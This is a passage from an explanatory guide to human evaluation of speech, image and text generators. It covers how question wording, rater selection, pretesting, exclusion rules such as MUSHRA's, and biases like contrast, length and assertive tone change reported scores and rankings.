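Each wording was rated by a different group of nine listeners, so the wording may not explain all of these differences. In another part of the same study, nine other people living in the United States, also from Prolific, answered the "natural" question and rated VITS above Tacotron2, by 3.12 to 3.02. The group in the table rated Tacotron2 above VITS, by 3.23 to 3.14. The only stated difference between the groups is that the one in the table had to speak English as a first language. A new group of nine can apparently swap the top two systems even when the question stays the same.

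The published confidence intervals, about 0.1 points either side of each mean, do not include the variation that comes from how researchers pick raters. They treat a system's 450 ratings as independent, although only nine people gave them. Finkelstein, Camp and Clark (2023), in *Importance of Human Factors in Text-To-Speech Evaluations*, make the general point that the standard interval leaves out this variation.

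As a rough calculation, if listeners' preferences for VITS over Tacotron2 have a standard deviation of half a point, the average preferences of two groups of nine could easily differ by up to half a point. VITS scores 0.09 below Tacotron2 on the "natural" question but 0.78 above it on the distortion question, a change too large to put down to the listeners. Moving from "natural" to "all factors" lowers VITS relative to Tacotron2 by only 0.06, and VITS's last place rests on a score of 2.95 against 2.96. The study therefore gives good evidence that distortion and naturalness questions measure different things, even though researchers could publish either result as a mean opinion score, but only weak evidence that listing the factors changes the ranking.

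The labels may also have affected the ratings. Chiang and colleagues print the short-label wording with 1 as "poor" and 2 as "bad", the reverse of the usual telecommunications standard. This may be a misprint, but if listeners saw those labels, some may have been unsure which end of the scale was worse.

Smaller steps on a rating scale reduce the rounding problem that Ethayarajh and Jurafsky described. Nine of the 80 speech papers that Chiang and colleagues surveyed used half-point steps, so a listener who thought a recording fell between "good" and "excellent" could give it a 4.5 instead of having to choose a 4 or a 5, as on a whole-number scale.

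### Eight groups of raters

The other eight set-ups used the "natural" wording and varied the raters. Most raters came from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks. A "good record" means that a worker had completed at least 1,000 tasks and clients had approved at least 95% of their submissions.

| Raters | FastSpeech2 | Tacotron2 | VITS | Human recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
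| MTurk, no requirements | 3.70 | 3.62 | 3.78 | 3.86 |
| MTurk, good record, any country | 3.70 | 3.61 | 3.74 | 3.74 |
| MTurk, good record, United States | 3.73 | 3.73 | 3.79 | 3.87 |
| MTurk, good record, United Kingdom | 2.64 | 2.87 | 3.17 | 3.71 |
| MTurk, good record, India | 3.58 | 3.62 | 4.10 | 4.15 |
| MTurk, good record, passed a listening test | 3.17 | 3.51 | 3.96 | 4.16 |
| Prolific, United States | 2.81 | 3.02 | 3.12 | 4.12 |
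| Students at the researchers' university in Taiwan | 3.08 | 3.18 | 3.46 | 3.76 |

VITS comes first in every row, although the nine people who answered the same question in the wording test rated Tacotron2 slightly higher. The choice of raters had a much larger effect on the gap between VITS and human speech than on the ranking. MTurk workers with a good record, from any country, gave VITS and the human recordings the same score, while the Prolific group scored VITS a full point below the recordings. Two research teams using the same audio files could therefore have disagreed about whether synthetic speech had matched human speech.

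The listening test explains part of this. Chiang and colleagues played 90 MTurk workers with good track records ten pairs of recordings, one human and one synthetic, and asked which sounded more natural. More than half showed no consistent preference for the human voice. The 29 who chose it at least eight times out of ten then rated the 200 recordings. Someone guessing would have about a 5% chance of passing. Tacotron2 scored lower than FastSpeech2 without the test (3.61 to 3.70) but higher with it (3.51 to 3.17).

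Only the second of these differences is statistically significant. The raters who passed the test seem to have noticed a difference that the wider group of workers missed, which is a smaller disagreement than if the two groups had opposite tastes. The test also partly determined the result, because anyone who honestly preferred the synthetic voices failed, so the raters who remained were bound to favour human speech. A test like this is reasonable for finding flaws in a voice, but poorly suited to finding out whether the public likes it.

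The effect of location is harder to interpret. British workers distinguished clearly between the systems, while American workers hardly did. Chiang and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including differences in regional English and headphones, and a greater American tolerance of unnatural speech. Greater tolerance does not fit the Prolific group, who also lived in the United States and were among the harshest raters. Careless rating on MTurk is at least as likely an explanation. The researchers do not say which ranking is correct, because nobody knows the true one.

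*ODAQ* (2024) reports a similar difference between countries for recordings that researchers had degraded on purpose. Listeners at a laboratory in the United States generally gave higher scores than listeners at one in Germany. For recordings with the high frequencies removed, the gap was about 6 to 12 points on a 100-point scale. For another type of degradation, the two laboratories agreed almost perfectly. This does not fit well with the suggestion that the two groups understood labels such as "poor" and "excellent" differently, because that should affect the scores for every recording. A gap that affects only some kinds of flaw can change which system ranks first.

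### Context and answer format

Listeners also react to what they hear just before an output. In *Evaluating Long-form Text-to-Speech*, Clark, Silen and colleagues (2019) used voices that generated each sentence independently of the ones before it, so the audio of a sentence was the same whether listeners heard it alone or in a passage.

In one test, the synthetic voices read turns from conversations. The turns scored 3.8 to 4.0 when listeners heard them alone and rated their naturalness. They scored 4.3 to 4.4 when listeners first heard the previous turn in another synthetic voice and rated how appropriate the new turn was after it. Either the added context or the different question could explain the higher scores.

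A test with news articles avoids this problem. Listeners rated how appropriate a synthetic sentence was after hearing the previous sentence read by either a synthetic or a human voice. The same sentences scored considerably lower after the human voice, probably because the drop in quality was so obvious.

Clark and colleagues also had people rate whole paragraphs of news. The correlation between a paragraph's score and the average score of its sentences was only about 0.3. The weak correlation is probably partly noise, because each score averages just eight ratings, but an audiobook publisher should still be wary of a system that has scored well only on single sentences.

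With images, the answer format can change the order of systems. Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, had people judge how well pictures from four image generators matched the prompts. Raters either scored the whole picture, scored how well it showed each word of the prompt, or answered a list of questions about what the prompt had asked for. These are the average scores for one set of about 1,000 prompts, converted to a scale from 0 to 1:

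| | Whole picture | Each word | List of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| SD1.5 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Muse | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Imagen | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.84 |

SD1.5 ranks a close second and Imagen last in the first two formats, but in the third Imagen ranks second and SD1.5 last. A fourth format showed raters two pictures side by side and asked them to choose one. Ratings from the single-picture formats predicted their choice only about 70% of the time.

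Software wrote the questions in the third format, and some were wrong. When a prompt asked for a scene with no cars, raters had to say whether there were cars, so a correct picture lost marks. Other conflicts came from prompts that are hard to judge, such as "a futuristic sculpture" or a bottle of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that many raters may not know. On a second set of prompts, designed to test particular skills, SD1.5 came last in all three single-picture formats. After the team removed the prompts that raters disagreed about most, all four formats gave the same order on that set. Format seems to matter most when the right answer is unclear.

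*Automatic Dialect Adaptation in Finnish and its Effect on Perceived Creativity* (2020) changed the criteria along with the question format, so its differing results can't be attributed to format alone. Dialect poems lost to standard Finnish on a rating scale covering typicality, understandability and quality of language, among others. They did better on several qualities in a side-by-side comparison covering originality, creativity and artificiality. A poem in dialect can easily be both less typical and more original. The results came closest to a contradiction when standard Finnish did better if raters said whether a text was a poem, but dialect did better if they chose the more poem-like version. With ten poems and five raters for each, this is thin evidence about formats, but better evidence that "which poems are better?" was too vague a question to have one answer.

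### Concrete questions and preferences

Researchers in other fields have studied survey wording for decades. Hämäläinen and Alnajjar cite work going back to 1982, including a 2012 study of how wording affects the inflation consumers say they expect.

Hämäläinen and Alnajjar would ask concrete questions, such as whether the pun about becoming a vegetarian is humorous *because* "missed steak" sounds like "mistake". That is clearer than asking whether the line is funny, but it still combines two questions. A rater who answers "no" may have missed the wordplay, noticed it without finding it funny, or found the line funny for another reason, such as the idea of a vegetarian missing steak. It would be better to ask separately how funny the line is and what wordplay the rater noticed. Howcroft and colleagues found 50 evaluations that mixed criteria in this way, with questions such as "how grammatical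 and readable is this text?", where raters may weigh the two criteria differently.

When people are asked only which output they prefer, they decide for themselves how much each quality matters. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) compared poems by base models, which have only learned to continue text, with poems by instruct models, which have had further training to follow instructions. People judged short poems on four topics, such as coffee and sleep, for originality, pleasantness and overall preference. Base models wrote the poems rated most original on all four topics, and instruct models wrote those rated most pleasant. Four topics is a small sample, but the result suggests that raters who care more about originality could choose a different winner from raters who care more about pleasantness.

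Some researchers tell raters what to weigh. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), six people compared answers to programming requests and chose the one that better suited a described user. Their instructions said that correctness was not the criterion, so code that did not work could in principle win. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a large collection of human preferences, raters of code also had to consider whether it had enough comments and followed established style. For prompts in other languages, they had to mark down answers in the wrong language. Each instruction suits its purpose, but a 60% win rate would mean something different under each. Neither study tested a second set of instructions on the same pairs of answers, so they do not show how many preferences depended on the wording.

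### What readers need word for word

Readers can allow for these effects only if researchers publish the exact question, the label on every point of the scale, the full instructions, any practice examples, a screenshot of the rating screen, the order of the outputs, and the rules for recruiting and excluding raters. Translated studies also need to include the original wording.

Most of this fits in a short paragraph. Here is an invented example:

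> We recruited 24 native English speakers in Ireland through Prolific. Each had chosen the human voice in at least 8 of 10 test pairs; 17 others failed this test. Each person wore headphones, heard two practice clips and then rated the same 60 clips, one at a time, in a new random order. The question was "How natural does this voice sound? Ignore mispronounced names." The answer options were 1 (very unnatural), 2 (fairly unnatural), 3 (neither natural nor unnatural), 4 (fairly natural) and 5 (completely natural).

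The full instructions, the practice clips and the screenshot can go in an appendix. A reader can tell from the paragraph alone that the score does not measure whether the voice pronounces names correctly, and that it excludes ratings from people who could not hear the difference between a human and a machine.

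## How can an evaluation be tested before it is run?

Researchers can try the question on a few people beforehand to find out how raters might understand it, which readers can't learn from the published wording alone. Researchers can also rehearse the whole study, and build in checks that show whether each rater is paying attention.

### Asking people to think aloud

Survey researchers test questions with cognitive interviews, in which a person answers a draft question and explains how they reached the answer. The interviewer asks them to think aloud, or follows up with probes such as "What does 'fluent' mean to you here?" or "Why did you choose 3 instead of 4?". The interviewer wants to learn how the person understood the question, what information they used, how they reached a judgement and how they fitted it to the available answers. Most studies use 5 to 30 interviews.

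*An experimental test of the effectiveness of cognitive interviewing in pretesting questionnaires* (Lenzner, Hadler and Neuert, 2022) examined whether problems found in cognitive interviews also appear in a larger survey. In ten interviews about a question that asked people to rate their "overall financial knowledge" from 1 to 7, those who thought of stock markets rated themselves lower than those who thought of household budgets. The researchers then put the same question to 1,110 people online and asked what they had considered. About 26% had mainly thought of complex financial topics, 38% of their personal finances and 34% of both. The survey confirmed that people's ratings varied with how they interpreted the question. Those who had thought of complex topics rated themselves 3.74 on average, compared with 4.52 for those who had thought of personal finances.

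Another 1,090 people saw a revised question with a definition that covered both kinds of knowledge. The share who considered both hardly changed (33%), and the average rating rose by only 0.14 points. The new answers were slightly more closely related to people's financial behaviour and life satisfaction, but the improvement was not statistically significant. Lenzner and colleagues suggest that people may have skipped the long definition, and that two separate questions might have worked better. They recommend testing the revised question as well as the draft. The same advice applies to researchers who add a definition of "coherence" to their instructions, because raters may not use it.

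Interviews can also raise false alarms, because asking what a word means may prompt people to think of misreadings they would not otherwise have considered. They can miss rarer problems too. If one rater in ten would misread a question, ten interviews have about a 65% chance of including at least one such person. If one in twenty would, the chance is about 40%. *Pretesting Survey Questions Via Web Probing* (Lenzner and Neuert, 2017) compares face-to-face interviews with web probing, which puts the follow-up questions online. Web probing is quicker and cheaper and can reach more people, but no interviewer is there to pursue a vague answer.

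### Rehearsing the whole study

A pilot study is a small trial of the whole evaluation, from recruitment to the final analysis. It shows how long the task takes, whether raters tire and whether they use the whole scale. It also gives a first estimate of how much ratings vary, which helps researchers choose a sample size. It is poor at revealing misunderstandings, because a rater who misreads the question still gives a score that looks normal.

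*Crowdsourcing MUSHRA Tests in the Age of Generative Speech Technologies* (Lechler, Moradi and Balic, 2025) describes a pilot that changed the study's set-up. The researchers were comparing codecs, which compress speech, and needed a deliberately bad recording to mark the bottom of the scale. They first tried removing the high frequencies from the original. Participants found it hard to compare this muffled sound with the distortion that codecs cause, so they switched to a heavily compressed recording.

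Rehearsals can also catch plain mistakes. Reiter (2024), in *Common Flaws in NLP Evaluation Experiments*, summarises a paper he wrote with Craig Thomson and Anya Belz, *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP*. They were working on a project to repeat published evaluations in natural language processing (NLP), and found flaws in every study they tried to repeat:

| Type of flaw | Cases they found | A way to catch it |
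|---|---|---|
| Code | Workers saw the wrong texts; software combined the results incorrectly; the published code differed from the code the researchers had used | Follow a few outputs from the system to the results table |
| Data collection | A badly designed screen caused data-entry errors | Watch people use the screen |
| Exclusion | Researchers removed outliers inappropriately or dropped people ad hoc | Write the rules before collecting ratings |
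| Reporting | Numbers in the paper differed from the results | Generate the tables directly from the data |
| Ethics | Researchers revealed workers' IDs | Inspect the public data file before releasing it |

A dry run with fake outputs would expose some software errors. Suppose the team replaces each output with a label, such as "System A, output 7", and a tester rates every System A output 5 and every System B output 1. If the results table shows anything other than averages of 5.0 and 1.0, the software has displayed the wrong texts or mixed up the ratings. This test takes a few minutes and needs no raters. Watching people use the rating screen takes a little longer. *Cognitive Pretesting*, from the German social science institute GESIS, describes using screen recordings for this.

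Finding these errors early matters because peer reviewers probably won't find them later. Reiter points out that reviewers rarely have the code or the rating screen, and seldom have time to check the data. He cites a 2020 study in which Carlisle judged 1% of papers submitted to a medical journal worthless when he only read the papers, but 26% when he had the detailed data. Thomson and Belz (2024), in *(Mostly) Automatic Experiment Execution for Human Evaluations of NLP Systems*, blame many mistakes on work that researchers do by hand, and argue for automating as much of it as is practical. Automation would help with wrong texts and miscopied numbers, but not with badly worded questions.

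### A question that changes

In this invented example, researchers want to know whether news summaries contain claims that the original article does not support. Their draft question is "How accurate is this summary?", with answers from 1 to 5.

| Round | Who took part | What the researchers found | What they changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 people, thinking aloud | One summary said the mayor had been re-elected, which was true but not in the article. Three people gave it a 5 because they knew it was true, and three marked it down. | The question became "Does the summary contain any claim that the article does not support, even if you know it is true?" |
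| 2 | 6 new people, thinking aloud | Five answered "yes" for that summary. The sixth hadn't scrolled down to the article. | They put the article beside the summary. |
| 3 | 12 people from the planned pool of raters, in a full rehearsal | All 12 answered "yes", but each summary took about five minutes and people rushed the last ones. | They cut each session from 40 summaries to 15. |

The first round revealed the ambiguity, but only the second showed that the new wording worked and that the screen did not. A pilot alone might have missed both problems. With the draft question, the summary about the mayor would have averaged about 3.5, which looks normal.

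A table like this can go in an appendix. For each round, researchers should report the draft wording, the participants, the findings and any changes made. They should also say whether the main study included any of the same people or any ratings from the pilot, since people who helped fix a question understand it better than new raters will. Tests that found no problems are worth reporting too.

### Checking the raters

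Participants who don't read the instructions or listen to the recordings can give bad answers even to a good question. Researchers can plan checks of whether participants do both before the study, and run them during it.

Comprehension questions can identify people who skipped the instructions, for example by checking whether they know if a mispronounced name should lower the score. But someone can know a rule and still apply it badly, which practice ratings are better at revealing. Lechler and colleagues gave people three attempts at a practice screen where they had to rate the original recording highest and the damaged one lowest, with feedback if they failed. In *Rethinking MUSHRA* (Varadhan, Gulati and colleagues, 2024), listeners rated five practice samples and asked questions before rating 100 real ones. Feedback can teach people to give the answers the researchers want, so the right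 answer to a practice item should be beyond dispute.

An attention check is an instruction placed among the real tasks, such as "Choose 2 for this recording". Someone clicking at random on a five-point scale has a 20% chance of passing one check but less than a 1% chance of passing three. These checks do not detect people who pay attention but hear poorly or misunderstand the criterion.

Showing raters the same output more than once measures their consistency. A rater who gives the same recording an 80 and later a 40 is either guessing or applying a changing standard. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency that sets standards for audio tests, separates this reliability from discrimination, the ability to hear differences between recordings. Raters need both, because someone who gives every recording a 60 is perfectly reliable, but their ratings can't be used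 to compare recordings.

When a test includes the same item twice, researchers need to compare each rater's scores for it. Varadhan and colleagues entered one synthetic voice in a test twice, and its average scores were almost identical (68.99 and 68.47 out of 100). They took this as evidence that raters were highly consistent. However, the two averages would also have matched if half the raters had given the voice an 80 and then a 60, and the other half a 60 and then an 80.

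The last kind of check uses outputs whose scores should be predictable. Researchers can include a hidden reference, which is an unmarked human-made output that should score high, or a damaged output that should score low, such as a summary of the wrong article. This catches raters who are not reading or have reversed the scale, but it shows little about whether they can distinguish two good systems.

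The expected answer can also be wrong. For their Hindi test, Varadhan and colleagues degraded a human recording using a standard method, but listeners still rated it 70.8, higher than any of the three synthetic voices, probably because it kept its natural rhythm. A small pilot should have revealed the high score.

### The MUSHRA rejection rule

The best-known rule for dropping raters comes from a listening test called MUSHRA (multi stimulus test with hidden reference and anchor). On each screen, listeners hear several unlabelled versions of a recording and rate each from 0 to 100, with the original available for comparison. These versions include a copy of the original, called the hidden reference, and damaged copies, called anchors.

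Under the official standard, ITU's *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015), researchers drop a listener who rates the hidden reference below 90 on more than 15% of items, which means four or more items in a 20-item test. They also drop anyone who rates a moderately damaged anchor above 90 on more than 15% of items. If more than a quarter of listeners rate the anchor that high for a given item, the damage may be too slight to hear, and researchers should not drop anyone because of that item.

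The rule makes sense for compressed audio, because an exact copy of the original cannot be worse than the original. But a synthetic voice is not a damaged copy of a human recording, so it may have a livelier rhythm or a clearer sound than the person who read the sentence. A listener who gives the human recording an 85 and the synthetic one a 92 may be judging both correctly, but the rule will remove them if they do this often enough.

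Varadhan and colleagues found evidence of this problem with a system called StyleTTS2. When listeners compared unlabelled pairs of Tamil recordings, they preferred StyleTTS2 in 54% of cases and the human recording in 41%. In the MUSHRA test, however, StyleTTS2 averaged 71.4 and the human recordings 85.2. Even the higher average is below 90. The scale labels every score from 80 to 100 "excellent", so a listener could rate every human recording as excellent and still fail for scoring them below 90.

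The team also tried stricter and looser cut-offs on the Hindi ratings. Stricter cut-offs did not change the ranking, but they raised the score of the human recordings and lowered the scores of the synthetic voices. The human recordings' score rises almost automatically, because the rule removes listeners who rated those recordings low. A stricter rule therefore makes the gap between synthetic and human speech look larger than it was in the ratings from all listeners.

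Part of the gap may come from showing listeners a labelled original, which encourages them to reward similarity to it. When the team removed the label, StyleTTS2's deficit in Tamil fell from 13.8 points to 2.1. According to the standard, MUSHRA is for audio of intermediate quality, and results may be invalid if most of the systems score between 80 and 100. When no recording should count as the best possible, researchers can use ITU's *Method for the subjective quality assessment of audible differences of sound systems* (2019), which has no given reference.

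### Who is left after filtering?

A rule for screening participants can keep only the people who agree with the researchers. In the experiment by Chiang and colleagues, a qualification test based on preferring human voices reversed the order of two systems. The MUSHRA rule makes a similar selection after the ratings are collected. In a more extreme case, *Ready to Speak* (2026) asked listeners to judge how well different AI-written answers worked when the same synthetic voice read them aloud. The instructions identified one answer as the best and told listeners to rate its hidden copy near 100. This check reasonably identifies listeners who didn't follow the instructions, but it doesn't show that those who passed liked the answer.

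Exclusion rules also vary considerably between studies. *French Listening Tests for the Assessment of Intelligibility, Quality, and Identity* (2025) dropped 3 of 21 listeners, and *Subjective quality evaluation of personalized own voice reconstruction systems* (2025) dropped 1 of 25, under different rules:

| Source | Researchers drop a listener who... |
|---|---|
| ITU (2015) | rates the hidden reference below 90 on more than 15% of items |
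| *French Listening Tests* | rates it below 80 on more than 15% of items |
| *Ready to Speak* | rates it below 80 on more than 20% of items |
| *Subjective quality evaluation* | does not identify the reference correctly on all screens |
| Lechler and colleagues | rates the anchor above the hidden reference, or gives everything except the anchor the same score, on more than 20% of questions |

The last rule is the least likely to remove raters for their opinions, because it mainly tests whether they can hear obvious damage. It still catches careless ones. On a test with ten questions, someone who moved the sliders at random would fail about 95% of the time.

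Lechler and colleagues found that online listeners who passed their screening checks ranked the codecs in the same order as experts did. Scores for individual recordings correlated with the experts' scores at 0.95 on Prolific and about 0.9 on MTurk. They did not publish results for unscreened listeners, so it is unclear how much the screening helped.

Filtering is still necessary, since random answers make real differences harder to detect. Researchers can best guard against a self-serving rule by fixing it before they see any ratings, reporting how many people failed each check, and publishing the results with and without those people. Suppose 12 listeners give a human recording 95 and a synthetic voice 88, while another eight give the recording 80 and the synthetic voice 94. Among all 20, the synthetic voice scores higher, by 90.4 to 89.0. If a rule like MUSHRA's removes the eight, the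 human recording scores higher, by 95 to 88. Readers who see both results and the 40% failure rate can tell that the ranking depends on the rule.

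## Which biases affect raters' judgements?

Raters who follow the instructions and pass every check can still give misleading scores. Some of their errors are random noise, which partly cancels out when researchers average many ratings. A bias pushes ratings in a consistent direction, so averaging does not remove it.

People don't always give the same thing the same rating twice. In *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024) cite research on recommendation systems in which 65% of users changed a rating when they judged the same item again a short time later. Ratings in the middle of a scale tend to be less stable than very high or very low ones.

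Suppose raters' random errors have a standard deviation of one point, and raters also give one system an extra 0.3 points because its answers are longer. With 100 independent ratings, the 95% confidence interval for that system's mean extends about 0.2 points on either side of the estimate. With 10,000 ratings, it extends only about 0.02 points, but the preference for longer answers still inflates the mean by 0.3 points.

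A bias that raises every system's score equally does not change their ranking, though it can still mislead readers about whether any of the systems is good. A bias distorts comparisons when it favours one system's outputs over another's.

### Strict, lenient and cautious raters

Severity is a rater's tendency to give lower or higher ratings than others for the same outputs. It matters most when raters judge different mixes of systems. Suppose a strict rater gives every output a 3 and a lenient one gives every output a 4. If the strict rater judges 80 of system A's outputs and 20 of system B's, and the lenient rater does the reverse, A averages 3.2 and B averages 3.8, even though each rater scored the two systems equally. More ratings from the same two people, split the same way, would not remove this difference, but having each of them judge equal numbers of outputs from A and B would.

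Researchers can detect severity by comparing raters' average scores on outputs they all judged. They should report those averages and how they assigned outputs to raters. Statistical models can also adjust for severity, but *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that these models usually assume severity does not depend on the order in which a rater sees the outputs. That assumption fails if a rater gets harsher when tired.

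Other raters avoid the ends of the scale, a habit called central tendency or contraction bias. In the *ODAQ* listening test, the lowest average score for any recording was 10.6 out of 100, and most averages above 95 were for the hidden original. Averaging explains part of this, since an average can only reach 0 if every listener gives a 0.

Central tendency, the habit of avoiding the ends of the scale, makes systems look more alike than they are. One rater might give an excellent output a 5 and a dreadful one a 1, while a cautious rater gives them a 4 and a 2. A histogram of each rater's scores shows the habit, especially if the test includes a few outputs that clearly deserve the top or bottom score.

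### Order and contrast

An average output looks better after a terrible one. Raters also adjust to the whole set of outputs in a test and tend to spread their ratings over the full scale, even if every output is good. Researchers call this range-equalising bias.

In *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) measured this bias by repeatedly removing the worst systems from a test. They started with existing ratings of 187 speech systems, a few of which were human speakers. They then ran new tests with only the top 93, 46, 23 and 11, using 200 new listeners in total.

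In the original test, nobody gave a 1 to any recording from the top 11 systems, but when listeners heard only those 11, they gave many 1s. The system that came last in this test scored 1.28 points lower than it had originally, and in each of the other new tests at least one system dropped by about a point. Some of the drop may be luck, because systems chosen for high scores tend to do a little worse on a retest. But each system had about 300 ratings in the original test, so luck should explain only a small part of a drop that large.

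The narrower test was better at separating good systems. Of the 55 pairs among the top 11 systems, 25 differed significantly, compared with 2 in the original test. Leaving out weak systems therefore helps researchers compare strong ones, but it makes the lowest-scoring systems look worse than they are.

This bias makes it unsafe to compare mean opinion scores from different papers. Cooper and Yamagishi note that Tacotron 2 scored 4.53 in 2018, 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in a 2022 study. They stress that the listeners, sentences and training data also differed, but stronger competitors may explain part of the decline. Including a few of the same systems in successive tests would reveal such a shift, and every report should list all the systems raters encountered.

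Earlier questions can influence later answers too. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to give outputs an overall score, and another group to check for a list of errors before doing so. Errors were more strongly related to overall scores in the checklist group. The top two systems also swapped places, with Falcon 40B ahead of MPT 30B by 3.79 to 3.76 without the checklist but behind by 3.66 to 3.77 with it. The swap may be due to chance, since these gaps are small and the groups contained different people, but the order of the questions still belongs in the report.

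### The MUSHRA study in Hindi and Tamil

Context affects ratings particularly strongly when it includes a labelled example of good work, such as the original recording in a MUSHRA test. Varadhan and colleagues examined how such an example affects ratings of synthetic voices, using 246,000 ratings from 492 native speakers of Hindi or Tamil. Each listener rated 100 sentences in five versions: three synthetic voices (FastSpeech2, VITS and StyleTTS2), the hidden human recording and an anchor.

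In the standard Hindi test, VITS scored highest of the three systems with 67.65 out of 100, far below the human recordings at 84.18. In a separate test, 15 listeners compared each system directly with the human recordings on a scale from −3 to +3, without knowing which was which, and VITS was only 0.10 points behind.

The two tests use different scales, but within each one, VITS's gap to human speech can be compared with its lead over FastSpeech2. In the MUSHRA test, VITS trailed human speech by 16.5 points and led FastSpeech2 by 3.5, so the gap was nearly five times the lead. In the direct comparisons, it trailed human speech by 0.10 and led FastSpeech2 by 0.56, so the gap was less than a fifth of the lead. The tests therefore gave very different results for how close VITS was to a human voice.

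Varadhan and colleagues argue that the labelled reference recording leads listeners to reward voices that sound like it, which they call reference-matching bias. In a survey of 89 raters afterwards, 55% said that one synthetic voice was better than another because it was closer to the reference. The survey listed that reason as an answer option, so the figure may overstate how often listeners think this way.

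The ratings also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 20.6 points for VITS in Hindi, as wide as one of the scale's five labelled bands. Many listeners gave the same system very different scores for different sentences, which may partly reflect real differences in quality. Listeners' average scores for the same system also varied widely, which is harder to attribute to quality because they all heard the same sentences. The published confidence interval, only 0.38 points either side of the mean, does not show this disagreement.

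The team suspected that different listeners cared about different things. In the survey, 56% preferred a voice with excellent quality and two mispronounced words to one with average quality and no mistakes, while 33% preferred the second voice.

They tried two changes. One version of the test removed the labelled reference but kept its hidden copy. Another kept the labelled reference and gave listeners a scoresheet. A third combined both changes. On the scoresheet, listeners rated liveliness, voice quality and rhythm from 0 to 100 and counted mistakes. A formula averaged the three ratings, then subtracted 25 points for each skipped word, 10 for each severe mispronunciation, and 5 for each mild mispronunciation, unnatural pause or change of speed, digital artefact or sudden change in energy. A voice with ratings of 80, 90 and 85, one mild mispronunciation and one artefact would average 85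 and score 85 − 5 − 5 = 75.

| Test | VITS, Hindi | Human, Hindi | StyleTTS2, Tamil | Human, Tamil | Standard deviation for VITS, Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard MUSHRA | 67.7 | 84.2 | 71.4 | 85.2 | 20.6 |
| No labelled reference | 68.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 | 78.7 | 21.0 |
| Scoresheet | 75.6 | 90.9 | 88.8 | 94.6 | 11.0 |
| Both changes | 85.7 | 88.6 | 91.1 | 96.0 | 10.3 |

Removing the label halved the gap in Hindi. The human recordings lost 7.8 points and VITS gained only 1.1, so the label had mainly inflated the human score. In Tamil, the label also seems to have lowered StyleTTS2's score, which rose 5.3 points without it.

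The scoresheet roughly halved the spread but hardly narrowed the Hindi gap. The smaller spread does not prove better judgement, because the formula applies the same weights to the faults for every listener, and the researchers chose those weights. The scoresheet's clearest benefit is that it shows what went wrong. In Hindi, for example, VITS had nearly twice as many sudden changes in energy as StyleTTS2. The scoresheet also nearly doubled the test time.

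A smaller repeat in English with 30 listeners gave a similar result for the label. StyleTTS2 scored 9.4 points below human speech in the standard test, although listeners slightly preferred it in direct comparisons. With both changes, the gap narrowed to 1.1 points, but the spread did not clearly shrink.

### Length, polish and confidence

Judging whether a text reads well takes less time and work than checking whether it is true. Elangovan and colleagues draw on psychological research showing that people tend to believe statements that are easy to process. They connect this to the halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises the scores for specific qualities.

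Hosking and colleagues found signs of a halo effect when they showed raters answers written for a different request. The raters correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, although changing the request does not make an answer false or self-contradictory.

Their main experiment tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. They gave language models hidden instructions to sound cautious or authoritative, and asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors. The three researchers then checked a sample themselves as "experts". These are the shares of answers in which each group found a factual error, leaving out refusals:

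| Style | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, although the researchers found the most errors in them. If the evaluation had relied only on the crowdworkers, the assertive style would have seemed the most accurate.

The researchers' figures are rough because they checked only 300 answers across five styles, at most about 60 per style. The difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could be chance. The researchers also knew what they were testing and could probably recognise the tone. The crowdworkers' figures may be too low, partly because the team used the majority answer, which would hide an error that only one rater in four noticed. Even so, the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large to dismiss.

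The working conditions help explain this. Crowdworkers were told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, but they were paid 60p per pair of answers and earned a median of over £13 an hour, which implies that a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time they had to read two answers and check each for several kinds of error.

Studies often ask raters for a general impression of accuracy, even where mistakes are dangerous. Elangovan and colleagues sampled 19 papers from leading medical journals and found that nine used rating scales to judge whether AI answers were factually correct and complete. They recommend splitting each answer into individual facts and checking those, which reduces the influence of good writing on the result.

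Length has a similar effect. Hosking and colleagues found that raters preferred longer answers until repetition became a problem. In *Aligning Model Evaluations with Human Preferences*, Daynauth and Mars (2024) also found that raters favoured longer messages from a productivity app, even though they did not know which model had written each message and saw the messages in random order. Daynauth and Mars call this a bias, but their study cannot rule out that the longer messages were better.

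The best way to test whether length or formatting biases raters is to change only that feature. Researchers can show one group a concise answer and another group the same answer with padding, or show identical text with and without headings and bullet points. If the padded answer scores higher, raters are rewarding words that add nothing. An easier check is to see whether raters still prefer a system when the two outputs are about the same length. At a minimum, researchers should publish the average length of each system's outputs.

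### Familiar styles and suspected AI authorship

People may also give lower scores to language unlike their own, as raters did with the Finnish dialect poems. Elangovan and colleagues cite evidence that people find statements more believable from native speakers than from speakers with a foreign accent.

Researchers can test for familiarity bias by recruiting speakers of each dialect and comparing their ratings. Whether a low score from raters who don't speak the dialect is an error depends on the audience. Such a score would be unfair to a system that writes for speakers of the dialect, but useful to a national newspaper. Reports should therefore state which varieties of the language the raters speak, not only that they are "native speakers".

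Raters' beliefs about who made an output could also influence their ratings, though for a while raters could not reliably tell human and machine text apart. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked 780 crowdworkers whether short stories, news articles and recipes came from a person or a machine. The workers were right 57.9% of the time for GPT-2 and 49.9% for GPT-3, which is about chance. Short training raised accuracy for GPT-3 to 55% at most. Workers disagreed about whether spelling mistakes were a sign of a human or a machine author.

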